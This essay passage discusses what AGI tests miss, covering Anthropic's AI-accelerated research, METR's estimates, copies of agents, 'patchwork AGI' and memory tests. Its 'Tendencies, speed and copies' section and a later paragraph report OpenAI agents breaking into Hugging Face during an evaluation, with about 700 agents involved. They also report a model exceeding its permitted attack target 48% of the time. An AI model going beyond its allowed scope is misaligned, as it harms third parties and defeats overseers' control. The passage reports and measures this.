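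Anthropic's staff mostly used the models as assistants, and people remained in control of the research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Anthropic's research therefore seems to have sped up greatly without Recursive AI, and nobody has published an AGI score for the models involved. This is further evidence that AI can have large effects on research before it passes a broad AGI test.

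The factor of two is based on tests. METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* likewise limits the finding to "well specified tasks".

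Outsiders also have to place considerable trust in METR and Anthropic, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish defends the removal by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That may be true, but without the evidence the 80% estimate is nearly impossible to check.

Employees' estimates were far higher. In informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if a project is half programming and half waiting for experiments, and AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or 54% of the original time. It is then only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

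It is also unclear whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one, because the margin of error is wide. Anthropic said in August that it had not, but Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If AI caused 80% of an increase in research speed from 1 to 1.9, AI's contribution alone would be a speed-up of about 1.7, slightly below the threshold. The answer depends on measurements of research speed, so an AGI test would not help.

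### Tendencies, speed and copies

A system's effects also depend on what it tends to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a very difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is better at hacking, so a test of ability alone would be misleading about which model was more likely to exceed its permission. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and a model that behaves well in one situation may not in another.

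Speed matters too. As Burnell and colleagues point out, a system that fixes a fault in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both get the same mark. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

A company can also run many copies of an AI system. If the system programs as well and as fast as one competent person, 1,000 copies running day and night would do 168,000 hours of work a week, as much as 4,200 people working 40 hours each. On an AGI test, the system would still score the same as one programmer. But the company would benefit fully only if it could divide the work among the copies. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a long project usually has steps that depend on what somebody learned earlier. Adding copies would shorten such a project much less than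 it would shorten work on separate problems.

### Groups that are general only together

Nearly all AGI tests examine one system at a time. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general ability might first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills, even though no single agent is an AGI. They call this *patchwork AGI*.

Ten agents that each had full marks in a different one of the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and zero in the rest, would each have an AGI score of 10. If they could pass work to each other without losing anything, the group would score 100, but testing them individually would not reveal this. The Marcus–Brundage bet deliberately forbids sharing the tasks among ten separate systems. That is reasonable for a bet about one general machine, but an attack on a bank could do the same damage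 whether one system or several carried it out.

Cooperation is harder than this example suggests. The agent that plans has to recognise when it needs the agent that sees, describe the problem well and notice if the answer is wrong. Ten specialists who do this badly might achieve less than one mediocre generalist. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. This shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale, but not that a group can have every ability that its individual members lack.

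Burnell and colleagues' framework could cover some groups of AI systems, because they would test a whole system, including other AI systems it can call on. The framework would be much harder to apply to agents from different companies that meet online and trade services, since nobody could submit the group for testing.

### What a low score can show

AGI tests are most defensible as evidence about advanced AI when a system fails them. Hendrycks and colleagues consider long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck in current AI. A system without it must relearn the context in every session. If long, independent work requires memory and learning from experience, a system that fails tests of these abilities is unlikely to do such work, however well it does on exams.

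Suppose 95% of systems that can run a month-long research project alone would pass a certain memory test, and so would half of those that can't. Someone who thinks a new system has a 20% chance of being able to run the project should raise that to 32% if it passes and lower it to about 2% if it fails. Failing is strong evidence, and passing only weak evidence, because hardly any capable systems fail but many incapable ones pass.

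Some evidence supports the assumption that memory matters this much. METR compares its time horizons to the work of a new employee or a freelancer, because someone who already knows the project would finish the same task sooner. Much of that advantage comes from what the person has learned on the job and remembers. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games also nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the harness to preserve more of the model's earlier work.

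But that improvement came from the software around the model, which suggests that developers may be able to make up for a model's poor memory without fixing it. In Codex, OpenAI's programming product, Astra can keep notes when its context fills up and search what it wrote or read earlier. A memory test that bans outside tools, as Hendrycks and colleagues' does, might give this system a score of zero even if it could manage a project for a month.

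The week-long tasks in METR's November update are relevant to whether notes are enough, but they don't settle it. A task that takes a person a week may take an agent much less time and generate less to remember than a week in an office, where priorities change and colleagues refer to conversations from days before. Researchers could give Astra the memory test with and without notes, then compare the results with its performance on projects that actually last for weeks.
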